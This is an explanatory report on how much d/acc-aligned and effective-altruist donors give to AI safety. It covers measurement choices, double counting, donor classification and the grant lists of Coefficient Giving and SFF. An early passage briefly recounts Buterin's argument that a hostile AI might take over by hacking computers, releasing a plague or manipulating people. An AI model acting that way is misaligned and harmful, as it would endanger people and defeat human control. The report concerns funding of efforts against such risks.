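# How much money d/acc-aligned donors and effective-altruist funders give to AI safety

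## The two groups of donors and what counts as a year's giving

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over the systems. Two groups of private donors fund this work. One follows d/acc, a programme to speed up defensive and decentralized technology that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2023. Much of this group's money comes from cryptocurrency. The other group grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Any comparison of how much the two groups give each year depends on who belongs to each group and which of several possible sums counts as a year's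 giving.

### d/acc and its funders

Buterin introduced the term "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay published a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He wanted society to favour technologies that make it easier to protect people over those that make it easier to attack them. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. His examples include resilient physical infrastructure, vaccines, air filtering, secure computer hardware, and Community Notes, Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checking system.

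In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) distinguished the idea from enthusiasm for "decentralized AI" that neglects defence, from safety plans that rely on central control, and from attempts to slow technology in general. He also linked it to AI risk, arguing that a hostile AI might take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people, and that each route has a matching kind of defence. He still supported legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

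The best-known d/acc donor is Buterin. Balvi, his fund for open-source work against airborne disease, got its money from a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency. Entrepreneur First, which backs new startup founders, has run a programme under the related name "def/acc". 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, advertised the programme alongside its interview with Buterin.

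### Effective altruism and its funders

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit* describes effective altruism as a research field that looks for the world's most pressing problems and the best solutions to them, and as a movement of people who act on the answers. The term dates from 2011. AI safety is one of the movement's causes, along with global health, animal welfare and protection against pandemics, but more than 60 percent of grant dollars from associated organizations between 2012 and 2023 went to global health and development. A funder's total budget is therefore a poor guide to what it gives to AI safety. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in a year, but that sum includes grants to fight malaria and help farm animals.

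Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its AI safety grants total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The funders in the next tier each directed tens of millions in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the public grantmaking platform Manifund. This tier includes Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz.

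Organizations cannot formally join effective altruism, and the Centre for Effective Altruism keeps no register; it describes Open Philanthropy only as "inspired by" the movement. The two groups of donors also share some starting ideas. Buterin traced his central principle to effective altruist writing on "differential technology development", and he thanked Tallinn, among others, for comments on the 2023 essay.

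### Why people compare them

Much of the interest in these sums comes from a political argument about who shapes the debate on AI. In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had reshaped American opinion. He cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, against 39 percent in the United States (Fortune, 2025). The gap has many possible causes, and the polling cannot isolate the effect of one funder. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicted that people newly rich from AI companies would route their giving through a few aligned organizations, naming Coefficient and Longview. Grant totals can test these claims about scale, but influence is harder to measure, since a small grant to a well-placed policy group may change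 more than a large one to a laboratory.

Knowing how much each group gives also helps donors decide where to give, because a dollar usually adds most where others have given least. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that efforts to reduce AI risk remained badly short of money and that new philanthropists could have unusual impact. Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source projects, likewise wrote that d/acc "has a funding problem". In *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026), Owocki wanted better mapping and vetting of projects as well as more capital. Money may not be the only constraint for effective altruist funders either. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, described dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of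 advisers to find projects. Discussions of how much money the field has include both these hoped-for tens of billions and the much smaller hundreds of millions in grants.

### Six ways to measure a year's giving

An **announced sum** is the amount a donor publicly says it will give. It may be a maximum, as with Macroscopic's plan to give "up to $100m" across all its causes in 2026, and the donor may never give it. According to Manifund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety; the money seems not to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

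A **commitment** is a promise of money, often over several years. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026 over "three to seven years". Spread evenly, that is about €7 million to €17 million a year.

A **recommendation** is advice to whoever legally holds the money. Coefficient's staff choose grants but generally recommend them to other bodies for payment, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which Tuna and Moskovitz set up, or donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities. For Coefficient the distinction rarely changes the total, because more than 99.5 percent of the grants its leadership has conditionally approved have received funding, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. Other funders' recommendations can change more. SFF lowered the total for its main 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it,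 and in October it publicly withdrew its recommendation for one researcher, who had already received an earlier, smaller grant.

An **approved agreement** is a grant that the paying body has formally accepted, and a **disbursement** is money that has reached the recipient. The OpenAI Foundation, which belongs to neither group of donors, had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September 2026 but disbursed nearly $200 million, according to figures that Manifund relays from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy. Even at an efficient funder such as Coefficient Giving, a grant that staff approved in November could easily be paid the following year, because the median wait between approval and payment in 2024 was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad.

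The **recipient's spending** comes last, when an organization pays salaries or buys computing time. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* calls money "formally committed" once the grantee has spent it or signed a contract to spend it, whereas a donor's commitment comes near the start of the process. Recipients also use the word in the donor's sense. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from funders including Coefficient and SFF. That figure does not show how much FAR.AI received or spent that year.

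An invented grant shows how far the measures differ. Suppose a foundation's advisers recommend $12 million over three years for a research group, and the foundation promises and announces the grant in December 2025. Both sides sign the agreement in January 2026. The foundation pays $5 million in March 2026, $4 million in March 2027 and $3 million in March 2028. The group starts work in April 2026 and spends a steady $4 million a year.

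| Measure | Counted for 2025 | Counted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced sum | $12 million | $0 |
| Commitment, in full when the donor makes it | $12 million | $0 |
| Commitment, spread evenly over 2026–2028 | $0 | $4 million |
| Recommendation | $12 million | $0 |
| Approved agreement | $0 | $12 million |
| Disbursement | $0 | $5 million |
| Recipient's spending | $0 | $3 million |

Depending on the measure, the same $12 million grant counts as nothing, $3 million, $4 million, $5 million or $12 million of giving in 2026. Every row eventually adds up to $12 million, so the choice of measure would hardly matter over a long period of steady giving.

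A one-year snapshot can distort the comparison in either direction, because Coefficient's AI grants have grown quickly and some cryptocurrency gifts have come in lumps. Counting grants in full when they are awarded makes a growing funder's giving look larger than its payments. For example, if a funder awards three-year grants totaling $12 million in one year, $24 million in the next and $48 million in the third, and pays each grant in equal yearly parts starting in the year of the award, it pays out only $28 million in the third year. A donor who puts $60 million into a new fund that spends $10 million a year gives $60 million in the first year and nothing in the next five, even though projects receive money throughout.

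Disbursement fits a question about yearly dollars best. Funders more often publish the whole award, with or without the number of years it covers.

### Double counting

Regranting means passing donated money on to other recipients. An analyst who adds the original gift to the grants made from it counts the same dollars twice.

One example is BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. Good Ventures lists a grant to it of $25,649,888 over three years, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grant is for general support, so BlueDot may decide how to use it. BlueDot also makes its own grants. In late November 2026, the running totals on its *Grants* page came to about $11.9 million across nearly 1,500 awards, for work on both AI and biological risks. Adding the two figures gives about $37.5 million, which is correct only if none of BlueDot's grants came out of the Good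 Ventures grant. If all of them did, the correct total is $25.6 million. The answer is probably in between, but general support mixes with an organization's other income, and no public record shows which money funded BlueDot's grants. BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in all.

The division of work between the two organizations has also changed. In May 2026 they began jointly assessing applications to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* programme, with Coefficient making the final decisions. In September Coefficient handed the programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Awards to individuals that would once have appeared under Coefficient's name now appear under BlueDot's, so a count by name alone would add BlueDot as a new funder even though the money comes from the same donors.

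Duplicate records cause a related error. The BlueDot grant appears both on Good Ventures' website and in Coefficient's accounts of its own giving, and the payer's tax return may report it again. The solution is to count each dollar once, when it leaves the original donor, and to subtract transfers between funders on the same list. Moskovitz gives through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons, a newer platform for joint grant rounds. Those are separate gifts, so adding them is correct, but a table with one row per organization won't show how much of the field's funding comes from one person.

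### Three rules for drawing the line

Under the **purpose rule**, a gift belongs to the d/acc side if the donor says the purpose of their giving is to support defensive or decentralized technology. It belongs to the effective altruist side if the funder grew out of that movement or takes its advice from organizations that did. This rule comes closest to what people usually mean by the two groups, but it depends on what donors say about themselves, and many say little. Labels also mean different things to different people. MacAskill observes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that the public and many critics understand "effective altruism" quite differently from people inside the movement.

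The **wealth rule** sorts gifts by where the fortune came from, so all crypto-derived money goes in one group, whatever the donor believes. The origin of a fortune is often easier to establish than a motive, but the rule would group McCaleb with Buterin with no evidence that McCaleb holds d/acc views. It also measures what cryptocurrency has paid for, which is a somewhat different question.

The **grant rule** classifies money by what it buys, regardless of the donor. A grant for vaccines, secure software or air filtering counts as defensive whether it comes from Balvi or from Coefficient. Because both groups favour protective technology, this rule can move large sums from the effective altruist column into the defensive one. The amount depends on how a defensive grant is defined, which is open to dispute. Buterin accepted that some technologies fall on both sides, and saw the ambiguity as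 a reason to examine the principle more closely rather than abandon it.

All three rules leave open whether a grant concerns AI safety. Balvi's work on airborne disease would reduce the harm from a plague that an AI helped to design, but it would be just as useful against a natural one. If the d/acc total includes this work, the effective-altruist total has to include Coefficient's pandemic grants too, or the comparison will define AI safety more broadly for one group than for the other.

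## Why crypto wealth and d/acc views do not pick out the same donors

Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency and coined the term d/acc, but few other large donors combine crypto wealth with d/acc views. Several of the biggest crypto donors to AI safety give through or alongside effective altruist organizations, and some of the defensive technology that d/acc favours is funded with money made from Facebook.

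### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, invested the money he made from Skype in other technology companies, including the AI laboratory DeepMind. From 2020 to 2024, he also tied his giving to the price of ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum blockchain. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he publicly committed to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price in each of those years.

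In 2024 ether's lowest price was $2,100, so Tallinn's pledge came to 20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million. He reported $51 million in "endpoint grants", which go to organizations that do the work rather than ones that pass the money on. That was 21 percent more than he had pledged. He spent another $2 million on administration and grantmaking software. In 2021, when ether's low was $718.11, the same formula gave $14.4 million, and he reported $22 million. He noted that $1.9 million of the 2021 figure had gone to regranting organizations and that some of it probably did not belong in the total.

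The formula set a cautious minimum, since someone who held 20,000 ether could have met the pledge by selling on any day of the year, even at the lowest price. The minimum nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 because ether's yearly low did, without any new decision by Tallinn. The pledge does not show whether he paid in ether or how much of it he owned. It ended with 2024, but by late April 2025 he had made more than $4 million in new endpoint grants and promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round.

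The best public evidence about Tallinn's wealth is old. He told Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He was explaining why he had given Faculty AI, a London company, 350 ether and 50 bitcoins, worth about $750,000 in total when transferred. Selling the coins first would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. Kahn also cited an estimate that Tallinn was worth $900 million in 2019, but didn't specify the crypto share, which could be anything above half.

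That share may have changed a lot since. Tallinn invested in the first large funding round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Briefs' *Anthropic's Funding Round Just Made Each Founder Worth $8 Billion* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion in May 2026, so a small early stake could now be worth more than a large holding of coins. Tallinn has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. In 2025 he said that crypto prices and the difficulty of selling shares in private companies both limited what he could give. No newer breakdown of his fortune seems to be public.

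Tallinn's case exposes a weakness in the wealth rule. Suppose an investor buys $10 million of ether with money from a software company, and the ether grows to $200 million. The investor then moves $50 million of it into an AI company, and that stake grows to $1 billion. A gift from the stake could count as software money because the original funds came from software, as crypto money because ether paid for the stake, or as AI money because most of the gain came from the AI company. Tallinn's fortune may have grown in a similar way, but outsiders cannot see how much came from each source.

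Tallinn's stated priorities are easier to find. Manifund lists restricting AI through certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. It also lists setting good examples of AI's use, through AI that assists human intelligence, AI healthcare, safety specifications and controls built into hardware. Tallinn said in 2025 that his priorities page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, so the list is a rough guide.

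Tallinn and Buterin both favour restrictions, which for Buterin include liability laws, but they differ in emphasis. Buterin presents defensive technology as the main programme and restriction as a fallback, whereas Tallinn devotes a full, separate list to restrictions.

Tallinn's grants cover the same range. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its 2025 recommendations for his money included $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the parts of a dangerous virus, and $754,000 for its sister organization SecureBio. The two made up about 7 percent of the round. In 2024 he gave $1 million to the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal and about $3.6 million for work on "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that would enforce rules on how people use AI chips. Buterin could have made several of these grants.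 But in 2026 Tallinn's recommended grants included just over $1 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

SFF described its 2026 round in language closer to d/acc. It announced a Freedom Track for projects that protect free speech, privacy, private property and self-government, and warned that AI could concentrate authority in governments or companies. By default, recipients must also release their work as open source. The Freedom Track's recommenders recommended $31.2 million, far above the planned $2 million to $4 million. That sum is a poor guide to how much went to decentralization, because the recommenders in each track could consider every eligible application in the main round, whatever its subject.

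Tallinn has been part of the effective altruism movement for many years, and he has not publicly described defensive or decentralized technology as the overall purpose of his giving. Under the purpose rule, he therefore counts as an effective altruist funder, though a d/acc donor would welcome a substantial minority of his grants.

### Macroscopic

Macroscopic has a more direct link to cryptocurrency and a weaker one to d/acc. Ruairi Donnelly and three others founded it in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It was later renamed Polaris Ventures, and it still had that name when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and reporters began to look into Polaris's money.

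Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and became FTX's chief of staff in 2019. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute, FTX let early employees buy its new token, FTT, for 5 cents, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly's lawyer said he asked to take $562,000 of his salary in FTT, which bought about 11.2 million tokens, and that FTX sent them to the charity at his request. At the opening price, the tokens were worth $11.2 million, 20 times what he had paid.

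The lawyer, Jason Halperin, whose client had an interest in the answer, insisted that the tokens "were not FTX's funds", according to TechStory. If the tokens were Donnelly's pay, the gift was his own, but if they were company property, FTX's creditors had a better argument for getting the money back.

Either way, the money began as crypto wealth. CryptoPotato, also relaying the Journal, reported that most of the charity's wealth came from this first transfer. How much the charity made is less clear. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reported that it made $150 million from tokens sold at $1, but 11.2 million tokens at that price would bring in only $11.2 million. To reach $150 million, the charity must have sold at an average of more than $13 or made money on other investments. About $30 million was still in its FTX account when the exchange failed,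 and the charity asked the bankruptcy court to release it.

As with Tallinn, AI shares may since have become a larger source of the nonprofit's money than the original one. *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026), a page on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, lists Anthropic's first two major funding rounds among the nonprofit's past investments and says the nonprofit gave about $30 million in grants in 2025.

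Macroscopic Ventures' maximum of $100 million for 2026 is a poor estimate of its AI safety giving. The figure also covers animal welfare and work against fanatical ideologies, and it may include investments. In a profile on a nonprofit jobs site, Macroscopic wrote that it deploys up to $100 million a year "in grants and investments", though its grants page, as quoted by Manifund, describes giving that amount to organizations and individuals. An investment in a company can return money to the investor, so adding it to other funders' grants would overstate total giving.

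Within AI, Macroscopic aims to prevent conflict between advanced systems, stop malevolent people from misusing them, and improve the welfare of AI systems that may have experiences. Its grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation. One way it tries to prevent misuse is through information security, which a d/acc donor might also fund, but its stated aims don't make decentralization or defensive technology the purpose of its giving. Macroscopic therefore counts as an effective altruist funder under the purpose rule, although the wealth rule would group it with crypto donors.

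### Jed McCaleb and the Navigation Fund

McCaleb co-founded the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, and he set up the Navigation Fund in 2023. The EA Forum page *The Navigation Fund* cites a 2023 post by Vincent Weisser about a job opening for someone to direct "$20M annually for AI safety", but the page's own text describes $20 million a year across several causes. If the page's text is right, the fund never promised the whole amount to AI safety.

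Tax filings show little sign of AI safety grants from the fund. It took in $1.31 billion in 2023, according to Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' filings, but the grants described for that year total about $4 million and went to farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and climate change. If McCaleb's gift is counted when it reached the fund, he was one of the largest donors anywhere in 2023, though almost none of the money had yet reached a working charity.

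In 2024 the fund gave $35.1 million in nine grants, according to Form 990-PF figures on Grantable, a service for grant seekers. Grantable's *Climate Change Grants* lists five of them as examples, totalling about $5.5 million. The only one plainly connected to AI is $47,000 for the logistics of a project on digital sentience. New York University received $5 million for a "new program area", which is too vague to classify. Some of the remaining $30 million could have gone to AI safety, so the filing summaries support but do not prove Manifund's cautious judgement about the missing money.

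The fund is still making grants. The Navigation Fund's *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems* reports grants of more than $60 million a year across all causes. Counting that figure, or the old $20 million, as AI safety money would be a mistake.

McCaleb's earlier gifts are better documented. In 2020 and 2021 he gave about $993,000 through several rounds run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The largest grant, $250,000, supported work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and others went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 80,000 Hours. Effective altruists commonly support these recipients. At its launch the Navigation Fund said it wanted AI to benefit humankind, a goal that almost any donor in the field could share. McCaleb is a crypto donor under the wealth rule but is hard to classify under the purpose rule.

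### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the most prominent crypto donor in effective altruism was Bankman-Fried. That February, he and his colleagues opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. Effective altruists ran it, and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, advised it. By September, the fund had committed about $160 million across all causes.

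FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promises, so the $160 million overstates what recipients received. Lawyers for the bankrupt company sought money back from some recipients, working through a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group, beginning with the largest. The fund adds nothing to current yearly totals, but in a historical series its grants would count as crypto money given for effective altruist purposes. It closed a year before Buterin proposed d/acc.

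### Defensive giving without crypto wealth

Donors whose wealth did not come from crypto also fund defensive projects. Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook, gave far more than Tallinn to some of the most recognizably defensive projects in SFF's 2026 main round.

| Recipient | Moskovitz | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $896,000 | $31,000 |
| SecureDNA | $662,000 | $30,000 |
| Trustless TEE, a secure-hardware project | $830,000 | $344,000 |
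| Total | $2,388,000 | $405,000 |

The amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations. Moskovitz's total is almost six times Tallinn's, but one round is weak evidence of what either man prefers. In 2025, when Tallinn was the main round's only funder, he gave the first two organizations more than Moskovitz did in 2026. Still, counting only crypto donors' gifts would miss most of the money these three projects received in the 2026 round.

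AI companies also pay for defence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the AI Safety Fund with money from AI companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. The recipients had responded to calls for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and on testing AI agents and synthetic content. One grant went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats that imitate known proteins. The OpenAI Foundation, whose money does not come from a crypto fortune, has also made biological and cyber defence part of its programme.

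### Where each donor falls

Of the donors considered here, only Buterin is both a crypto donor and, by his own account, a d/acc donor. But in 2021, before the term "d/acc" existed, he made a large gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI.

| Donor | Purpose rule | Wealth rule | Grant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | d/acc | Crypto | Mostly defensive; the 2021 gift is disputable |
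| Tallinn | Effective altruist | Crypto on the 2020 evidence; perhaps AI shares now | Split |
| Macroscopic | Effective altruist | Crypto at the start; perhaps AI shares now | Mostly other work, with some information security |
| McCaleb | Neither | Crypto | Too little recent AI safety giving to classify |
| FTX Future Fund | Effective altruist | Crypto | Split |
| Moskovitz | Effective altruist | Not crypto | Split |

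Tallinn and Macroscopic are the active donors whose classification matters most. In 2025, SFF recommended about $34 million of Tallinn's money and Macroscopic gave about $30 million, though some of this went to causes other than AI safety. Classifying donors by the source of their wealth instead of the purpose of their giving moves this roughly $64 million out of the effective altruist column for that year. Most of the money in the other column would then come from people who do not describe their giving in d/acc terms.

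The purpose rule is the better default for comparing d/acc with effective altruism. It puts Tallinn and Macroscopic on the effective altruist side and McCaleb outside both groups. Crypto-derived money can then appear as a separate figure that overlaps with both. Moskovitz's giving changes columns only under the grant rule, and then only part of it does.

These assignments have to be based on the donor, not the platform. Until 2025, SFF's main rounds could be treated as almost entirely Tallinn's money. But in the 2026 main round, Tallinn supplied $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million, so labeling all of SFF's money as crypto wealth would misclassify Moskovitz's share, which comes from Facebook.

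## Grant lists published by the large AI safety funders

Most of the best-documented effective altruist giving comes from funders that publish lists of their grants. The lists include recipients and amounts, so outsiders can check them, unlike a promise. The lists also have gaps, and the largest funder's lists have the biggest ones.

### Coefficient Giving's lists for 2025 and 2026

Coefficient keeps a separate grant list for each of its funds. Two of them, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund, pay for most of its AI work. The first covers the risks of advanced AI, and the second global catastrophic risks more broadly.

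In autumn 2026, Manifund filtered both lists by year. For 2025, the AI fund had 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the opportunities fund had 43 worth $85.0 million. For 2026 so far, the AI fund had 75 grants worth $240.6 million, and the opportunities fund had 13 worth $46.3 million. The AI fund's average grant grew from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026.

Manifund combines the two funds and reports that Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. That is probably too high, because it counts every grant from the broader fund as AI safety. Leaving out the broader fund entirely would probably give too low a figure, since Coefficient's work on catastrophic risks includes training and events that bring people into AI safety. The 2025 lists therefore support a figure between $324 million and $409 million, not counting any grants missing from them.

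According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the lists contain the "vast majority" of each fund's grants. Staff usually add a grant within a few months, but sometimes wait for the recipient to announce it. They leave out a few grants where publicity could endanger recipients or make their work much less effective, for example in a hostile political setting. They also combine some similar grants into one entry. They wrote short summaries of most grants until mid-2025, so it is harder to tell what more recent grants are for.

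The listed amounts are recommendations. Open Philanthropy described the entries in its old database as grants and impact investments it had recommended. But most recipients on the lists have probably received at least a first payment, because Coefficient Giving prefers recipients not to discuss a grant publicly until the money has arrived, and only then confirms that the grant is public.

### Coefficient's own totals

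Coefficient Giving has also published totals that do not depend on its grant lists. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organizations they work in). The total had more than doubled in a year, and Oehlsen expected it to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

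| Coefficient figure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fund, public list | – | $324.3 million | $240.6 million by autumn |
| GCR Opportunities Fund, public list | – | $85.0 million | $46.3 million by autumn |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, own total | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety only, own total | $46 million | $157 million | – |
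| Biosecurity, own total | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

Oehlsen's total of $351 million is $26.7 million more than the AI fund's list for the same year, but the two figures may not cover the same grants. She did not name AI policy among the areas in her total. If she left it out and the list includes it, the list is missing more than $26.7 million. If some of the fieldbuilding money in her total came from the opportunities fund, the AI fund's list is missing less. Adding her total to the opportunities fund's $85.0 million could count some grants twice.

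The best single figure for 2025 is $351 million, because Coefficient can see the grants it has not published and Oehlsen's description is closer to AI safety than the combined scope of the two funds. But the figure is a total of commitments, and nobody outside Coefficient can reconstruct it grant by grant.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the list alone. In it, Alexander Berger wrote that technical AI safety giving more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Yet the AI fund's list has only 189 entries for that year, even though it also covers other kinds of AI work. Staff must have combined some grants, left some out, or recorded some under another fund or year. Combining grants lowers the count without changing the dollars, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how many projects Coefficient supports.

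Berger also reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. He did not say how much of that outside money went to AI. Some of the $351 million may therefore have come from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, and those donors may report the same gifts in their own accounts.

### What the $1 billion for 2026 covers

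Manifund describes the 2026 figure as $1 billion for all catastrophic risks, which would include engineered pandemics, but two Coefficient staff members have applied it only to AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected about $1 billion of AI grantmaking from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from other funders that Coefficient advises. Oehlsen also applied the figure to AI and gave a separate total for biosecurity. Their reading is more likely to be right because they both work on these grants.

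Muehlhauser's figure covers all of one donor's AI grantmaking, while Oehlsen's covers all the money Coefficient commits to the areas she named. Adding other donors' money to Oehlsen's figure could therefore count some of it twice.

The $1 billion is also a forecast, and Coefficient's expectations changed quickly during 2026. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff might spend their time helping start organizations that could use more money later. By September, Oehlsen expected AI giving to nearly triple. Her forecast deserves more weight than an ordinary target because most of the year had passed and Coefficient had already made August's commitments. The final total was not yet public in November.

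### Missing and shifting entries

The 2026 list is much less complete than the 2025 one. By autumn the AI fund's list had $240.6 million for the whole year so far, about $111 million less than Coefficient's commitments in August alone. Manifund identified three large grants that were missing:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving and Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far
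- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy
- $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety

These grants come to at least $240 million, almost exactly as much as everything on the AI fund's list for 2026. They bring the documented total to about $481 million, less than half of what Oehlsen expected for the year.

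Ordinary publication delays may explain much of the gap. If staff take a few months to publish a grant, many of August's commitments would not have appeared by the start of November. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions, approving the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, so a few late entries can change the year's total substantially. However, the AI fund's count for 2026 stayed at 75 through the first half of October.

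Totals for past years can also change, so they depend on when the lists are consulted. In the second half of September 2026, the opportunities fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Because 2025 had ended almost nine months earlier, Manifund inferred that staff were redating some grants or moving them to other categories. Two weeks later, the same fund had one more grant for 2026, worth about $1.2 million.

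A single grant can have two published amounts. Good Ventures lists a February 2025 grant to Global Shield, which advocates policies against global catastrophes, at $2.17 million, while Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed it at $2.32 million. Good Ventures may have paid only part of it. Coefficient Giving also works through donor-advised funds and an affiliate called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, which could have paid the rest. Or the grant may have been amended later and only one list updated. An analyst who matches grants across the two lists by amount would count this one twice.

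### Large grants that last several years

Coefficient's totals include the full value of multiyear grants. Redwood's $70 million grant works out to about $35 million a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, received a three-year renewal of $68 million, or about $23 million a year. Together the two grants add $138 million to the 2026 commitments but would pay for only about $58 million of work in a typical year.

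No public source gives the average length of Coefficient's AI grants. If every grant lasted two years, and Coefficient paid half in the year of the award and half in the next, its payments in 2025 would be half of the $168 million it committed in 2024 plus half of the $351 million it committed in 2025. That is about $260 million, a quarter less than its 2025 commitments. If commitments reach $1 billion in 2026, payments that year would be about $676 million, a third less than commitments. Coefficient would still be growing very fast on these assumptions.

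Investments make the accounting harder. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures will, by default, donate their shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The donations are meant to leave them with no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policies they fund. The charity reports that such investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

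If Coefficient invested $20 million in a company that secures AI systems and gave the shares to a malaria charity, the company would have $20 million to spend on security and the charity would have shares of uncertain value. An analyst could record the money as AI safety spending, a global health gift, or both. For a comparison of AI safety funding, it is sensible to count the $20 million once, under AI, and ignore the shares. This investment would be closer to a grant than Macroscopic's investments are, because Coefficient would give up any return.

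### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF's list gives more detail about each grant than Coefficient's does. It shows the donor, the organization the grant supports and the charity that receives the money, and it marks any conditional part of the grant. But the entries are recommendations, and SFF publishes many of them before any money has moved.

SFF allocates grants through the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and the donor decides how far to trust each recommender. Software combines these judgments into proposed amounts, which the donor can adjust before SFF announces them. The donor has therefore agreed to the published amounts in principle, although some grants may still fall through for practical reasons.

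The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended 88 grants totaling $34.33 million of Tallinn's money for 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Recipients had already received $6.15 million of this through Speculation Grants, which are quick awards made before a round ends. Another $18.47 million was awaiting payment without a matching condition, and the remaining $9.71 million was conditional on recipients raising money from other donors. Some Speculation Grants were larger than the final recommendations, which added $0.59 million and brought the expected total to $34.92 million.

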